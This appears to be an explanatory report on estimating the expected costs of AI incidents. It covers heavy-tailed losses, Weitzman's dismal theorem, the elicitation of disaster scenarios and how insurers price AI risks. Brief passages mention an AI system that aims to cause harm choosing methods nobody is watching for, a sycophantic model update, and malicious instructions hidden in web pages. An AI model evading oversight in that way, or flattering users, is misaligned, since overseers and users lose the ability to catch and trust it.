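This is only weak evidence against adding up the expected costs of AI incidents, because the banks were estimating a 1-in-1,000-year loss, which is harder to estimate than an average. Five years of records have about a 0.5 percent chance of including such a loss, and the estimate depends heavily on how losses are linked.

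Some of the committee's reasons do apply to AI. Past records are unlikely to show the size of a new kind of loss, whether it is a fine for misconduct or the damage from a new kind of AI agent. An AI developer would also have a reason to choose low estimates if its required safety spending depended on its own total.

Regulators still use a single figure, which banks now calculate by multiplying a measure based on their income by a factor that reflects their losses over the past ten years. This method is cruder, because a bank that has just fixed its worst problem still has the old losses in its record, but every bank uses the same formula and outsiders can check the result.

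### The case for a total

The best reason to calculate a total is that many moderate losses can add up to a large one. If AI adds $500 billion a year to a country's economy and 20 kinds of incident each cost $20 billion a year, each kind offsets only 4 percent of the gain, but all 20 together offset 80 percent.

A list that excludes items below a minimum cost can miss many small losses that have a large total. Anderson and colleagues left out any crime that cost less than $10 million a year worldwide. That is sensible for a short table, but a thousand kinds of incident costing $5 million a year each would add up to $5 billion a year.

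Jackson makes the argument for AI with four imagined futures. He assumes that AI brings a large benefit in all of them and varies only the harm it does:

| Scenario | Incidents | Overall result for the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly small and local | Large gain |
| 2 | Larger or more frequent, with some spreading between firms or countries | Small gain |
| 3 | Frequent and large, often spreading across whole industries or countries | Small loss |
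| 4 | Close to catastrophic, with harm spreading worldwide | Large loss |

Jackson then imagines a race in scenarios 2 and 3. One country gets advanced AI first. A rival gets it later but has 5 percent lower costs from incidents, and in the end the rival is ahead. His chart of the race is only an illustration, so showing how this happens requires invented numbers.

Suppose AI brings each country $100 billion a year. Incidents cost the leader $98 billion a year, so it keeps $2 billion. The rival starts ten years later and loses $93.1 billion a year to incidents, so it keeps $6.9 billion. The leader is $20 billion ahead when the rival starts, but the rival catches up in about four years. If the leader's incidents had also cost the rival $1 billion a year while it waited, catching up would take about six years.

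The result is very different if incidents cost the leader only $20 billion a year. The rival's 5 percent advantage is then worth $1 billion a year. The leader would be $800 billion ahead after ten years, and the rival would need 800 years to catch up. A small advantage in handling incidents decides the race only if incidents use up nearly all of the benefit, as scenarios 2 and 3 assume. Jackson accepts that handling incidents well matters less in the milder futures.

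He doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, how many incidents there would be or what they would cost in dollars, and he describes the cost of incidents so far as relatively modest. His scenarios are a good reason to want to know the total, but they are not evidence that it is large.

An analyst also could not tell which scenario the world is in just by adding up incident reports. The costs Jackson counts include unrest caused by job losses, which most incident databases would not record. In scenarios 3 and 4, incidents also spread from one firm or country to another, so estimates that treat each incident as a separate event would give too low a total.

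Another argument for a total is that it can track change even if its level is wrong. If a government counts only half of all losses every year, a doubling of its total still means that losses have doubled. But, as with counts of incidents, the total can rise because reporting has improved, even if losses have not increased.

Anderson and colleagues also kept the categories separate so that they could measure change. In their 2019 update, they found that payment fraud had more than doubled in value since 2012 but fallen slightly as a share of all payments. A total would have shown only the increase, even though payments had become slightly safer.

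### What a defensible total would report

Suppose a government publishes the expected cost of AI incidents to its residents in 2026. It uses 2026 dollars, counts only harm beyond what would have happened without AI, and leaves out spending on prevention. With invented numbers, the estimate might look like this:

| Item | Average | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud using AI | $400 million | $200 million to $800 million | Survey of victims |
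| Mistakes by companies' AI agents | $150 million | $100 million to $250 million | Company records |
| Outages of AI services | $80 million | $40 million to $160 million | Two past outages |
| Overlap: fraud through hijacked agents | −$30 million | −$50 million to −$20 million | Company records |
| Total | $600 million | $390 million to $1 billion | |
| Attacks on the power grid | No estimate | | |
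| Damage to elections | No estimate | | |

Readers can use the stated scope and units to see what they can compare the total with. Anterola and colleagues point out that the $500 billion cybercrime baseline does not match the $1 billion threshold in California law, partly because the baseline covers a year of damage and the threshold applies to a single incident. Ten thousand frauds of $100,000 each would cost $1 billion in a year, but none of them would come near the threshold.

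When criminals hijack a company's AI agent to steal money, both the victims' survey and the company's records would include the loss, so the overlap has its own row. A reader who disagrees with the $30 million estimate can change it without redoing the rest.

When the errors in the separate estimates are unrelated, some of them cancel, so the range for the total is narrower than the sum of the separate ranges. Adding all the low ends gives $290 million and adding all the high ends gives $1.19 billion, but the true cost would be that low or that high only if every estimate were wrong in the same direction. With unrelated errors, the range is closer to $390 million to $1 billion. If several of the estimates depend on the same guess about how many losses go unreported, their errors will not cancel, and the government should publish a wider range.

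Readers also need to know the assumptions behind each end of a range. NIST, the US government's standards institute, reported a low and a high estimate of what cybercrime costs US companies. The low estimate assumes that companies that did not answer a survey lost nothing, which NIST calls unlikely. The high estimate assumes that the average US company lost as much as the average company that answered. Someone who knows why companies did not answer can judge which estimate is closer to the truth. NIST also ran a simulation, in which 90 percent of the results were below $473 billion, or 2.5 percent of GDP.

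The costs left out of a total can be larger than the total. In 2012 the security company Symantec put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at $110 billion. According to Clayton, this figure left out $274 billion for repairing the damage, as well as all theft of intellectual property.

The government's table has a blank row for attacks on the power grid, which could add more to the total than all the other rows combined. A 1-in-100 chance each year of an attack that costs $100 billion would add $1 billion to the expected cost and bring the total to $1.6 billion. That is well outside the published range, which covers only the items that have estimates.

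## Rare and unlisted disasters that can dominate the total

The government in that example has no estimate for attacks on the power grid, and there may be worse disasters that it hasn't thought of. Both gaps are hard to fill, because when losses vary enormously in size, the average can depend mostly on events that have never happened, and nobody can estimate the cost of a disaster they haven't identified.

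### How a few huge losses can set the average

Losses have a heavy tail if a few very large events make up much of the total. The NotPetya attack, for example, cost about $13 billion, as much as 13,000 attacks of $1 million each. People's heights don't have a heavy tail because they roughly follow a bell curve, where only 0.13 percent of values are more than three standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the average (Conte and Kelly, 2021). Even the tallest person in a city barely changes its average height.

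A common model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. Suppose the smallest loss is $1 million. A number called the tail index controls how quickly larger losses become rare. If the index is 1, one loss in 10 exceeds $10 million, one in 100 exceeds $100 million, and so on. A lower index makes large losses more common. For any index above 1, the average loss in millions of dollars is the index divided by the index minus 1:

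| Tail index | Losses above $1 billion | Average loss | Share of the average that comes from losses above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 in 32,000 | $3 million | 3 percent |
| 1.1 | 1 in 2,000 | $11 million | 50 percent |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Infinite | All of it |

When the tail index is 1, losses between $1 million and $10 million add $2.3 million to the average. Losses between $10 million and $100 million add another $2.3 million, as does every further tenfold range, so the average has no limit. When the index is below 1, each range adds more than the one before it.

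Real losses have an upper limit, so an analyst can get a finite average by setting a cap. With an index of 0.8, the tail is so heavy that the average depends largely on the cap chosen. The average is about $12 million if no loss can exceed $1 billion, and about $155 million if losses can reach $100 trillion. Only 1 loss in 250 would exceed $1 billion, but including those losses makes the average 13 times as large. The dollar value placed on extinction also matters, because a cap at Posner's $600 trillion gives an average of $224 million and a cap at $80 quadrillion gives $602 million.

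The average of past losses is usually lower than the true average. Suppose the index is 1.1, so the true average is $11 million, and an analyst has records of 100 losses. The largest will typically be about $92 million, but losses larger than that account for 64 percent of the true average. The average of the recorded losses will typically be about $5 million. Occasionally the records will include a giant loss, and their average will be far too high.

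The analyst could try to estimate the index from the same records, but 100 losses are too few for a precise estimate. If the true index is 1.1, the estimate will usually fall between 0.9 and 1.3. An index of 1.3 implies an average loss of about $4 million, while 0.9 implies an infinite average.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that this problem can overwhelm cost-benefit analysis altogether. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, called his result the "dismal theorem". His main example is climate change, but the argument covers any disaster with no known upper limit, and he lists runaway computer systems among the other candidates. It has four steps:

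1. Nobody knows how widely outcomes vary. Even if future living standards follow a bell curve, analysts have to estimate its spread from limited data. The true spread may be larger than their estimate, and allowing for that gives the curve a heavy tail. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it thin.
2. Money matters more to people who have less of it. On a common assumption, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to people who have lost half of what they consume, and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99 percent.
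3. As the possible disasters get worse, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than their probability falls. The expected benefit of having a little more in the future is therefore infinite.
4. To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, below which society dies. He bases it on something like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole. The higher that value, the more society should pay for protection, and the expected benefit again rises without limit.

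How much people should give up to prevent a disaster that ends civilisation depends on how much avoiding it is worth, which nobody knows and records of past disasters can't show. Suppose the chance of such a disaster is 1 in 200. If avoiding it is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption per person, Weitzman calculates that people should give up 83 percent of their consumption to remove the risk. At 100 times, roughly what he takes an ordinary life to be worth, the same formula gives 33 percent, and at 10,000 times it gives 98 percent.

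Weitzman concludes that a cost-benefit estimate for a rare, extreme disaster could be wrong by any amount, depending on where the analyst cuts off the tail of possible losses. He does not conclude that anyone should spend nearly everything on prevention. His dismal theorem doesn't apply to losses with a natural limit. For example, a retailer whose chatbot promises false refunds can't lose more than the company is worth, so it can use ordinary averages.

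### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010) argues in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that the theorem holds only under strong conditions. One is that an extra dollar becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. If that were true, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of impact. Real societies accept some tiny risks of ruin when removing them would cost too much.

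*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) shows that the infinity disappears if the value of an extra dollar has any upper limit. A thin tail can then justify more spending than a heavy one. Pindyck compares two forecasts of global warming that both give about a 10 percent chance of 4.5°C or more. The heavy-tailed forecast gives a much higher chance of 20°C, but the thin-tailed one gives a higher chance of at least 2°C (36 percent instead of 23 percent). If 20°C is not much worse than 5°C, the thin-tailed forecast can be more worrying.

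Weitzman had already answered part of this objection by pointing out that setting a limit replaces infinity with a large number, whose size still depends on where the analyst set the limit without much evidence. He later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas of his approach than to its details (Weitzman 2011).

Nordhaus's other condition is that the tail must be heavy enough. He measured large falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found a tail index of about 4. For falls of more than 70 percent, the index was about 2.4, with a wide margin of error. Using a rough index of 3, he calculates that the theorem would apply only if halving people's consumption made an extra dollar at least 16 times as valuable to them, which he considers a larger increase than is normal.

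Nordhaus's formula seems to contain a slip. With the tail index measured his way, an eightfold increase would be enough, which Pindyck places well within the normal range. The data are therefore less reassuring than Nordhaus suggests. They also come from countries that could trade with others or receive aid, which would be impossible in a worldwide collapse.

Nordhaus's most useful point for safety spending is that the theorem is about total expected loss and includes no policy. If the worst asteroids are too big for anyone to deflect, they may make up most of the expected loss from asteroids without affecting how much to spend on deflection.

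Nordhaus also suggests a test for whether the tail matters to a decision. Suppose a city is deciding how far from a fault line people must build. It first considers only earthquakes with at least a 1 percent chance each year, and sets the distance at 100 metres. It then repeats the analysis with rarer earthquakes included, down to 0.1 percent, then 0.01 percent and lower. If the distance settles at 120 metres, the city can stop adding rarer earthquakes. If it keeps growing, from 200 metres to 400 to 1,000, the policy depends on the cut-off and the city can't use cost-benefit analysis to choose a distance.

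Rare events can matter a great deal even when expected costs are finite. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes around half or more of the expected harm from climate change to outcomes with a probability of 5 percent or less. He notes that most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes, are at least that unlikely in any year. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, agrees that analysts need to study rare events carefully, but finds no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

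Weitzman's practical advice holds up fairly well against these objections. He would devote less research to refining estimates of the most likely outcomes, and more to finding out how bad the worst ones could be and what could be done quickly if they began. For AI, that might mean testing whether operators could shut down a widely used model within an hour, rather than refining an estimate of next year's chatbot errors.

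### Disasters that nobody has listed

All of these calculations start with a disaster that somebody has already thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to find more of them. They divide disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that "God alone knows", and they try to move disasters from the third group into the second. Their process repeats three steps:

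1. One team writes a detailed scenario of an AI disaster.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, estimates its probability and cost.
3. The organisers combine these figures with estimates for disasters that have already happened, publish the result and ask for a new scenario.

A US government programme already asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. In one exercise, a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta spreads radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres downwind, and insurers estimate what they would pay for property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. Carpenter and colleagues sketch a similar scenario for AI, in which a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 subway passengers to it. The AI version would be harder because underwriters would have to estimate a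 probability as well as losses.

Describing a possible disaster in more detail makes its loss easier to estimate but its probability harder to use. An insurer can look up which buildings stand near a particular street corner in Atlanta, but the chance of a bomb there on a given morning is close to zero. To get a useful expected cost, the insurer would need the probability of any similar attack in any city and a typical loss for such attacks.

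A sensible precaution is to have some people write the scenarios and others estimate their probabilities. A vivid story can make a disaster seem more likely than it is, especially to the person who wrote it. Carpenter and colleagues argue that independent underwriters would find it easier to give a frightening scenario a low probability.

Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that analysts who don't speculate will underestimate the expected cost. Suppose imaginable disasters that have never happened have an expected cost of $100 million a year. An analyst who counts only 30 percent of that cost will underestimate the total by $70 million a year. This result follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, one of which is that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. Carpenter and colleagues have not tried the process on AI, so they have no evidence that the underwriters'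 figures would be accurate. They acknowledge that estimates of losses from imagined disasters can't be checked against real events. Their model also assumes that the average loss is finite, which rules out a Pareto tail with an index of 1 or below.

The process can't show that a list is complete. Carpenter and colleagues leave disasters that nobody has imagined as an unknown remainder, and warn that people who speculate may become overconfident that this remainder is small. New scenarios give a partial check. If each one adds $50 million a year to the expected cost, the list is clearly incomplete, but if the additions shrink to $1 million, either the list may be nearly complete or the team may have run out of ideas. An AI system trying to cause harm might even prefer methods that people hadn't imagined, because nobody would be watching for them.

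A more systematic search could rely less on imagination. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework in which assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to and the areas of life it could affect, and ask what could go wrong with each. This should catch some disasters that people inventing scenarios would miss, but it can still miss dangers that don't fit any of the categories.

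### When the reasoning behind an estimate is wrong

Even when a disaster is on the list, its estimated probability may be far too low because the argument behind it contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is correct only if the report's reasoning is sound. The full probability has two parts:

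- the chance that the reasoning is sound, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is
- the chance that the reasoning is flawed, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its reasoning is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of flawed reasoning then adds a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, making the total probability about a thousand times the report's figure. For a disaster that would cost $100 trillion, the expected cost rises from $100,000 to about $100 million.

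An estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the chance of a serious flaw is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though lives depend on them, and one check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results.

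If an estimate of one in a billion is flawed, it is probably too low, because almost any other figure is higher. Correcting for possible flaws matters much less for ordinary risks. If the report had put the chance at 10 percent, allowing for the same flaw rate would barely change it.

A second argument can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, there is a one-in-a-million chance that both are flawed. With the other numbers unchanged, the probability of catastrophe falls to about two in a billion. Two safety tests that depend on the same assumption about how an AI model behaves would not give this benefit, because one mistake could undermine both.

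The weakest number in the calculation is the chance of catastrophe if the reasoning is flawed, which Ord and colleagues simply suppose is 1 in 1,000. Anyone could use the same numbers to give a far-fetched disaster a one-in-a-million chance and demand large sums to prevent it. Philosophers call a version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", in which a big enough threat can justify almost anything if tiny probabilities count.

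*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this objection hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair reply, but arguments for high probabilities can be flawed too. If someone puts the risk at 10 percent, but there is an even chance that their argument is wrong and the true risk is 1 in 1,000, the combined estimate is about 5 percent. Allowing for error halves this estimate, whereas it multiplied the one-in-a-billion estimate by a thousand. Claims that a disaster is almost impossible therefore need much more careful checking than claims that it is fairly likely.

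### What to do about the blank row

The government with the $600 million total still has to decide what to publish about the power grid. Suppose its specialists put the yearly chance of a major attack between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the cost between $10 billion and $1 trillion. The expected cost then ranges from $10 million to $10 billion a year.

It could publish the $600 million alone, with a note that it excludes the grid. This keeps the better estimates usable and is enough to choose between two measures against fraud. But people may drop the note, as the cybercrime researchers feared, and treat the missing cost as zero. Weitzman objects to this habit of setting a probability to zero just because it is small and uncertain.

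It could instead include the grid and publish a range. With the other items kept at $600 million, the total would run from $610 million to $10.6 billion. This is more complete, but nearly all of the range comes from the grid row, and supporters and opponents of more spending could each quote the end that suits them. The range also leaves out disasters that nobody has listed.

The third option is to publish the $600 million and treat the grid as a separate decision. Suppose a $50 million-a-year programme would halve the chance of an attack. The break-even probability depends on how much the attack would cost:

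| Cost of an attack | The programme pays for itself if the yearly chance is above |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 100 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |

If officials accept the specialists' range for the probability, the main question is whether an attack would cost more than $100 billion. If they are confident that it would, they should buy the programme, and they don't need to settle whether the worst case is $200 billion or $1 trillion. This is usually the best way to choose safety measures, because officials only have to guess at figures that could change their decision.

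Judging each programme alone works less well when there are many rare disasters to consider. A hundred programmes at $50 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year, and officials might approve them all without noticing the total. They would still need to compare the programmes with one another and with other ways to spend the money.

Some measures reduce both everyday losses and disasters, and the savings on everyday losses lower the break-even probability. The emergency response team described earlier pays for itself if the yearly chance of a payment-system failure is above 8 in 1,000. Without its savings on familiar business failures, that chance would have to be above 12 in 1,000.

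## What insurers can and cannot price

An insurer has to pay claims even if it estimated them badly, whereas a government can simply leave the power grid out of its estimates. The insurer loses money if its estimates are too low and loses customers if they are too high. It also has to add up thousands of risks and hold enough money for a bad year. The risks insurers will cover, and the prices they charge, are therefore a practical test of whether anyone can estimate and add up the costs of AI incidents.

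### What makes a risk insurable

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses six conditions from insurance theory. Losses should happen by chance, have a measurable frequency and severity, be independent of one another, and be limited in size. Customers must be able to afford the premium, and the insurer needs to limit moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take less care.

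The first two columns of answers in the table follow Leung and colleagues' ratings. The third applies the same conditions to a biological attack planned with the help of AI.

| Condition | A chatbot's error | A faulty update to a widely used model | A catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Yes | Yes | Partly, since attackers choose when to act |
| Measurable frequency and severity | Yes | Partly | No |
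| Independent losses | Yes | No | No |
| Limited maximum loss | Yes | No | No |
| Affordable premium | Yes | No | No |
| Limited moral hazard | Yes | Yes | Partly, since a developer with cover might take more risks |

The "yes" for measuring chatbot errors is generous. Leung and colleagues found no published claims data for any of the AI policies they studied.

A faulty update that hits many firms at once is hard to insure mainly because the losses are not independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a chatbot error that costs $1 million. Its expected claims are $100 million a year. If the errors are unrelated, claims will be between about $80 million and $120 million in 95 percent of years, so the insurer can charge each firm a little over $10,000 and rarely run short. If all the errors come from one faulty update that hits every firm, expected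 claims are still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays $10 billion in one year out of 100 and nothing in the rest.

This is accumulation risk, and selling more policies doesn't remove it. Suppose claims average $10,000 per customer in ordinary years, but $500,000 in the 1 year in 100 when an update goes wrong. The long-run average is $14,900. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula by which the standard deviation of the average claim never falls below about $49,000, however many customers the insurer has. An insurer with much less than $500,000 in assets per customer will fail in the bad year.

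A fault in one model could plausibly harm many firms at once, because so many depend on the same few models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80 percent of the market for models that other firms build on, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more agreeable, then withdrew it a week later because many users found the model sycophantic. A similar update that made a model careless with money could affect thousands of firms before anyone reversed it. The damage would be smaller if most developers of AI applications can switch to another company's model, as Trout and colleagues report.

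### What AI policies covered in mid-2026

Leung and colleagues mapped which AI risks insurers say they cover. They listed 55 threats, such as false statements by chatbots and fraud using faked video, and 26 insurance products as of May 2026. Fourteen of the products were AI policies or additions to existing policies, six were ordinary types of insurance such as cyber cover, and six were exclusions, which remove AI losses from a policy. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations, using AI models to help find and check sources:

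| Position | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The product expressly covers the threat | 243 | 17.0 percent |
| The product neither names nor excludes it ("silent" exposure) | 127 | 8.9 percent |
| The product excludes it | 91 | 6.4 percent |
| Not relevant, or no public position | 969 | 67.8 percent |

These counts show what insurers advertise. The coders marked a threat as covered if a product page named it. They did not see the contracts, so Leung and colleagues treat 243 as an upper limit. The counts also don't measure amounts of money. Malicious instructions typed by a user and those hidden in a web page are listed as separate threats, although they would usually lead to the same claim.

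Cover doesn't closely follow recorded harm either. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study that compared the map with 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the world changes, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may cost more than the lack of recorded incidents suggests, because slow failures tend not to make the news.

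Silent exposure, the risk insurers carry under policies that don't mention AI, is a problem for both insurers and policyholders. If criminals use a faked video of an executive to get an employee to transfer money, one policy may pay for the response, while recovering the stolen money depends on how a court reads another policy that never mentions AI. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent. Insurers had therefore accepted most of this risk without pricing it.

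Many insurers have responded with exclusions. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use a standard form that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion, which Leung and colleagues count as applying to 39 of the 55 threats. By mid-2026, US regulators had approved over 80 percent of the AI exclusion forms insurers had filed.

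Meanwhile, specialist insurers were selling new AI policies with limits of up to $50 million, and in March 2026 a Munich Re subsidiary launched one for small businesses. Eight of the products on the map cover false statements by AI, which some of the exclusions rule out, so an exclusion doesn't prove that insurers can't price a risk. But none of the products covers the combined losses of many customers when one developer's model fails.

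### Setting a price without past claims

Trout and colleagues propose a way to price policies for AI agents before there are enough claims to learn from. Their formula starts with an expected loss, which has three parts:

- Severity comes from past incidents, including similar ones without AI. Leaking a customer's records costs about the same whether an agent or an employee does it. Testers also try to make the system fail as badly as possible, to see how large a loss could get.
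- Probability comes from tests of how often the system fails at its normal work.
- Usage comes from records such as the number of requests to the model, much as some car insurers record how far people drive.

The insurer then adjusts for the system's design and the industry, adds a loading (an extra charge) for accumulation risk, and allows for profit. Suppose a retailer's chatbot makes a costly mistake in 1 of every 10,000 test conversations. It handles a million conversations a year, and each mistake costs $500, so the expected loss is $50,000. With invented adjustments, the price works out as follows:

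| Step | Adjustment | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | | $50,000 |
| A person approves large refunds | Multiply by 0.8 | $40,000 |
| Industry | Multiply by 1.2 | $48,000 |
| Accumulation risk | Multiply by 1.25 | $60,000 |
| Profit margin of 20 percent | Divide by 0.8 | $75,000 |

Tests improve on past claims because they measure the system the customer is using now and can distinguish a well-designed chatbot from a carelessly designed one built on the same model. But they can lead to double counting. If the testers included the human approval step, the 1-in-10,000 failure rate already reflects it, and applying the 0.8 as well gives the retailer credit for that step twice.

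The accumulation loading is the weakest part. Trout and colleagues say it is the most uncertain term, and they give no method for calculating it. Because the loading is a multiplier, the retailer would halve its accumulation charge by halving its everyday mistakes, even though a faulty update to the underlying model would do it just as much harm.

For now, insurers mostly protect themselves by setting low coverage limits and excluding failures of the underlying model. That exclusion is hard to apply because an investigator may need detailed logs, and may have to rerun the same requests on the model alone, to show that the model, rather than a retailer's own settings, caused a loss.

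Trout, the report's lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents and so has an interest in insurers believing that they can price this risk. The report proposes the formula but gives no evidence of how well the formula's prices match later claims.

Xu and colleagues also had no insurance claims data. They price each task separately, using the record of what the agent did, the value of what it could damage and the terms of the policy. To check their assumed losses, they collected 31 public cases, most of them ordinary cyber incidents and software failures. The cases ranged from an $812 dispute over an Air Canada chatbot's advice to a 2024 cyberattack on the payments company Change Healthcare, which the company expected to cost $2.3 billion.

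These cases were used only to check that the severity estimates were plausible, not to estimate frequency, because claims histories for AI agents don't exist yet. This restriction is sensible because restoring a deleted database costs about the same whoever deleted it, but the number of databases that hackers deleted last year can't be used to predict how many an AI agent will delete next year.

In a simulated set of customers, charging everyone the same price gave an average error of about $17,700, and pricing by task cut it to $569. The simulation generated both the agents' actions and the expected losses from the same assumed failure rates, so the result shows that the method can recover those assumptions, but not that its prices would match real claims.

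### Why a premium is not the cost to society

Even an accurate premium would measure something different from the harm. Suppose a firm's AI incidents have an expected cost to society of $100,000 a year. With invented numbers, the premium might be $60,000:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected cost to society | $100,000 |
| Harms that nobody can sue over | −$30,000 |
| Failures of the underlying model, which the policy excludes | −$20,000 |
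| Losses below the deductible or above the limit | −$15,000 |
| Expected claims | $35,000 |
| Loading for accumulation and uncertainty | +$15,000 |
| Administration and profit | +$10,000 |
| Premium | $60,000 |

A liability policy pays only when the firm is legally responsible. Trout and colleagues note that harms spread thinly across society are uninsurable because people can't sue over them. For example, a firm's premium may not change even if its chatbot slightly misleads a million voters.

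The deductible is the part of each loss that the customer pays, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay. With a $2,000 deductible and a $500,000 limit, a $1,000 loss produces no claim, and a $10 million loss produces a claim of $500,000. Because someone else bears the losses above the limit, the insurer can set a sound price without knowing how bad the worst losses could be. For example, if losses start at $1 million and have a tail index of 1, the average loss is infinite, but a policy with a $50 million limit pays an average of $4.9 million.

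Loadings, however, raise the premium above the expected loss. In one example from Xu and colleagues, a coding agent repairs a program and then updates a live database. The expected loss is $6,453, and the average of the worst 5 percent of outcomes is about $18,300. Their formula adds 5 percent to the expected loss, then 30 percent of the worst-case average and $50 for administration, for a premium of $12,324. In simulations without outside capital, premiums with that 30 percent charge covered claims and administration only 24 percent of the time. Charging the full worst-case average raised that to 80 percent, but it would also raise the premium in the example to about $25,000, with no change in the expected harm.

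Trout and colleagues cite estimates that cyber insurance covers between 1 and 10 percent of all cyber losses. An estimate of total losses based only on insurers' payments would therefore be too low by a factor of 10 to 100.

The difference between the premiums with and without a safety measure can be more useful than either premium, because it reflects how much the insurer thinks the measure reduces claims. That reduction is part of the cost the measure avoids. Cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25 percent for good security, and nuclear insurers have long varied premiums by up to about 40 percent after safety inspections. Such discounts will usually understate the benefit to society. For example, halving every kind of harm in the table would save society $50,000 but reduce expected claims by only $17,500.

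### Insurers as regulators

Discounts and inspections also give insurers some influence over how careful their customers are. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when this influence outweighs moral hazard. Suppose an AI developer spends $10 million a year on safety, then cuts that to $7 million after buying insurance because the insurer will pay for accidents. The policy makes the public safer only if the insurer's conditions then push spending above $10 million.

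In the United States, insurers and anaesthetists pooled malpractice claims to find out what was going wrong, and doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid 15 to 25 percent less for cover. Anaesthesia deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, according to Trout and colleagues, though better equipment and drugs may account for some of the fall. But Trout and colleagues also acknowledge cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged customers to hide information that could be used in court.

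Trout argues that insurers can help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the customer. A developer whose chatbot makes frequent mistakes will lose sales, so it already has a reason to fix them. It has much less reason to prevent a rare disaster that would mostly hurt strangers, especially if its founders are overconfident or it could never pay for the damage.

But policies typically exclude these risks. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing up to about $50 billion, and almost none above that. An insurer would have to hold enormous sums in reserve for an event that may never happen, and few customers would pay for that. Insurers may also withdraw cover suddenly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they excluded terrorism from many policies, which halted large construction projects and grounded airlines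 until governments stepped in.

Trout proposes that governments require the largest AI developers to buy insurance for catastrophes, but not for routine losses. The requirement would encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. Developers would not be allowed to meet the requirement by each setting up their own insurer, because then nobody independent would check them.

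The main objection is that this insurer would have to price the risks that are hardest to estimate, with only a handful of customers to share them. The best evidence that it could do so comes from nuclear power. Trout and colleagues report that early nuclear insurers expected one serious incident in about 400 years of running a reactor, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report at the time estimated one in 20,000 years. However, nuclear insurers didn't have to price the worst case. In the United States, private insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry together covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. Reactors also run for decades with much the same design, whereas an insurer of AI developers would need to inspect new models every few months.

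## Getting from an expected cost to a safety budget

A government setting a safety budget needs to estimate how much expected cost a further dollar would remove. Similarly, an insurer that offers a discount for a safety measure has some idea of how much the measure reduces claims. If AI incidents have an expected cost of $100 billion a year, a programme that can remove 2 percent of that is worth at most $2 billion a year.

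The effect of a further dollar usually shrinks as a budget grows, because people tend to do the most useful work first. With invented numbers, three successive billions might achieve this:

| Spending | Expected cost it removes | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | $2 billion | gain of $1 billion |
| Second $1 billion | $1.2 billion | gain of $0.2 billion |
| Third $1 billion | $0.7 billion | loss of $0.3 billion |

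A $3 billion programme would save $3.9 billion, so it would pass a simple cost-benefit test. The government should still stop at $2 billion, because the third billion would save less than $1 billion.

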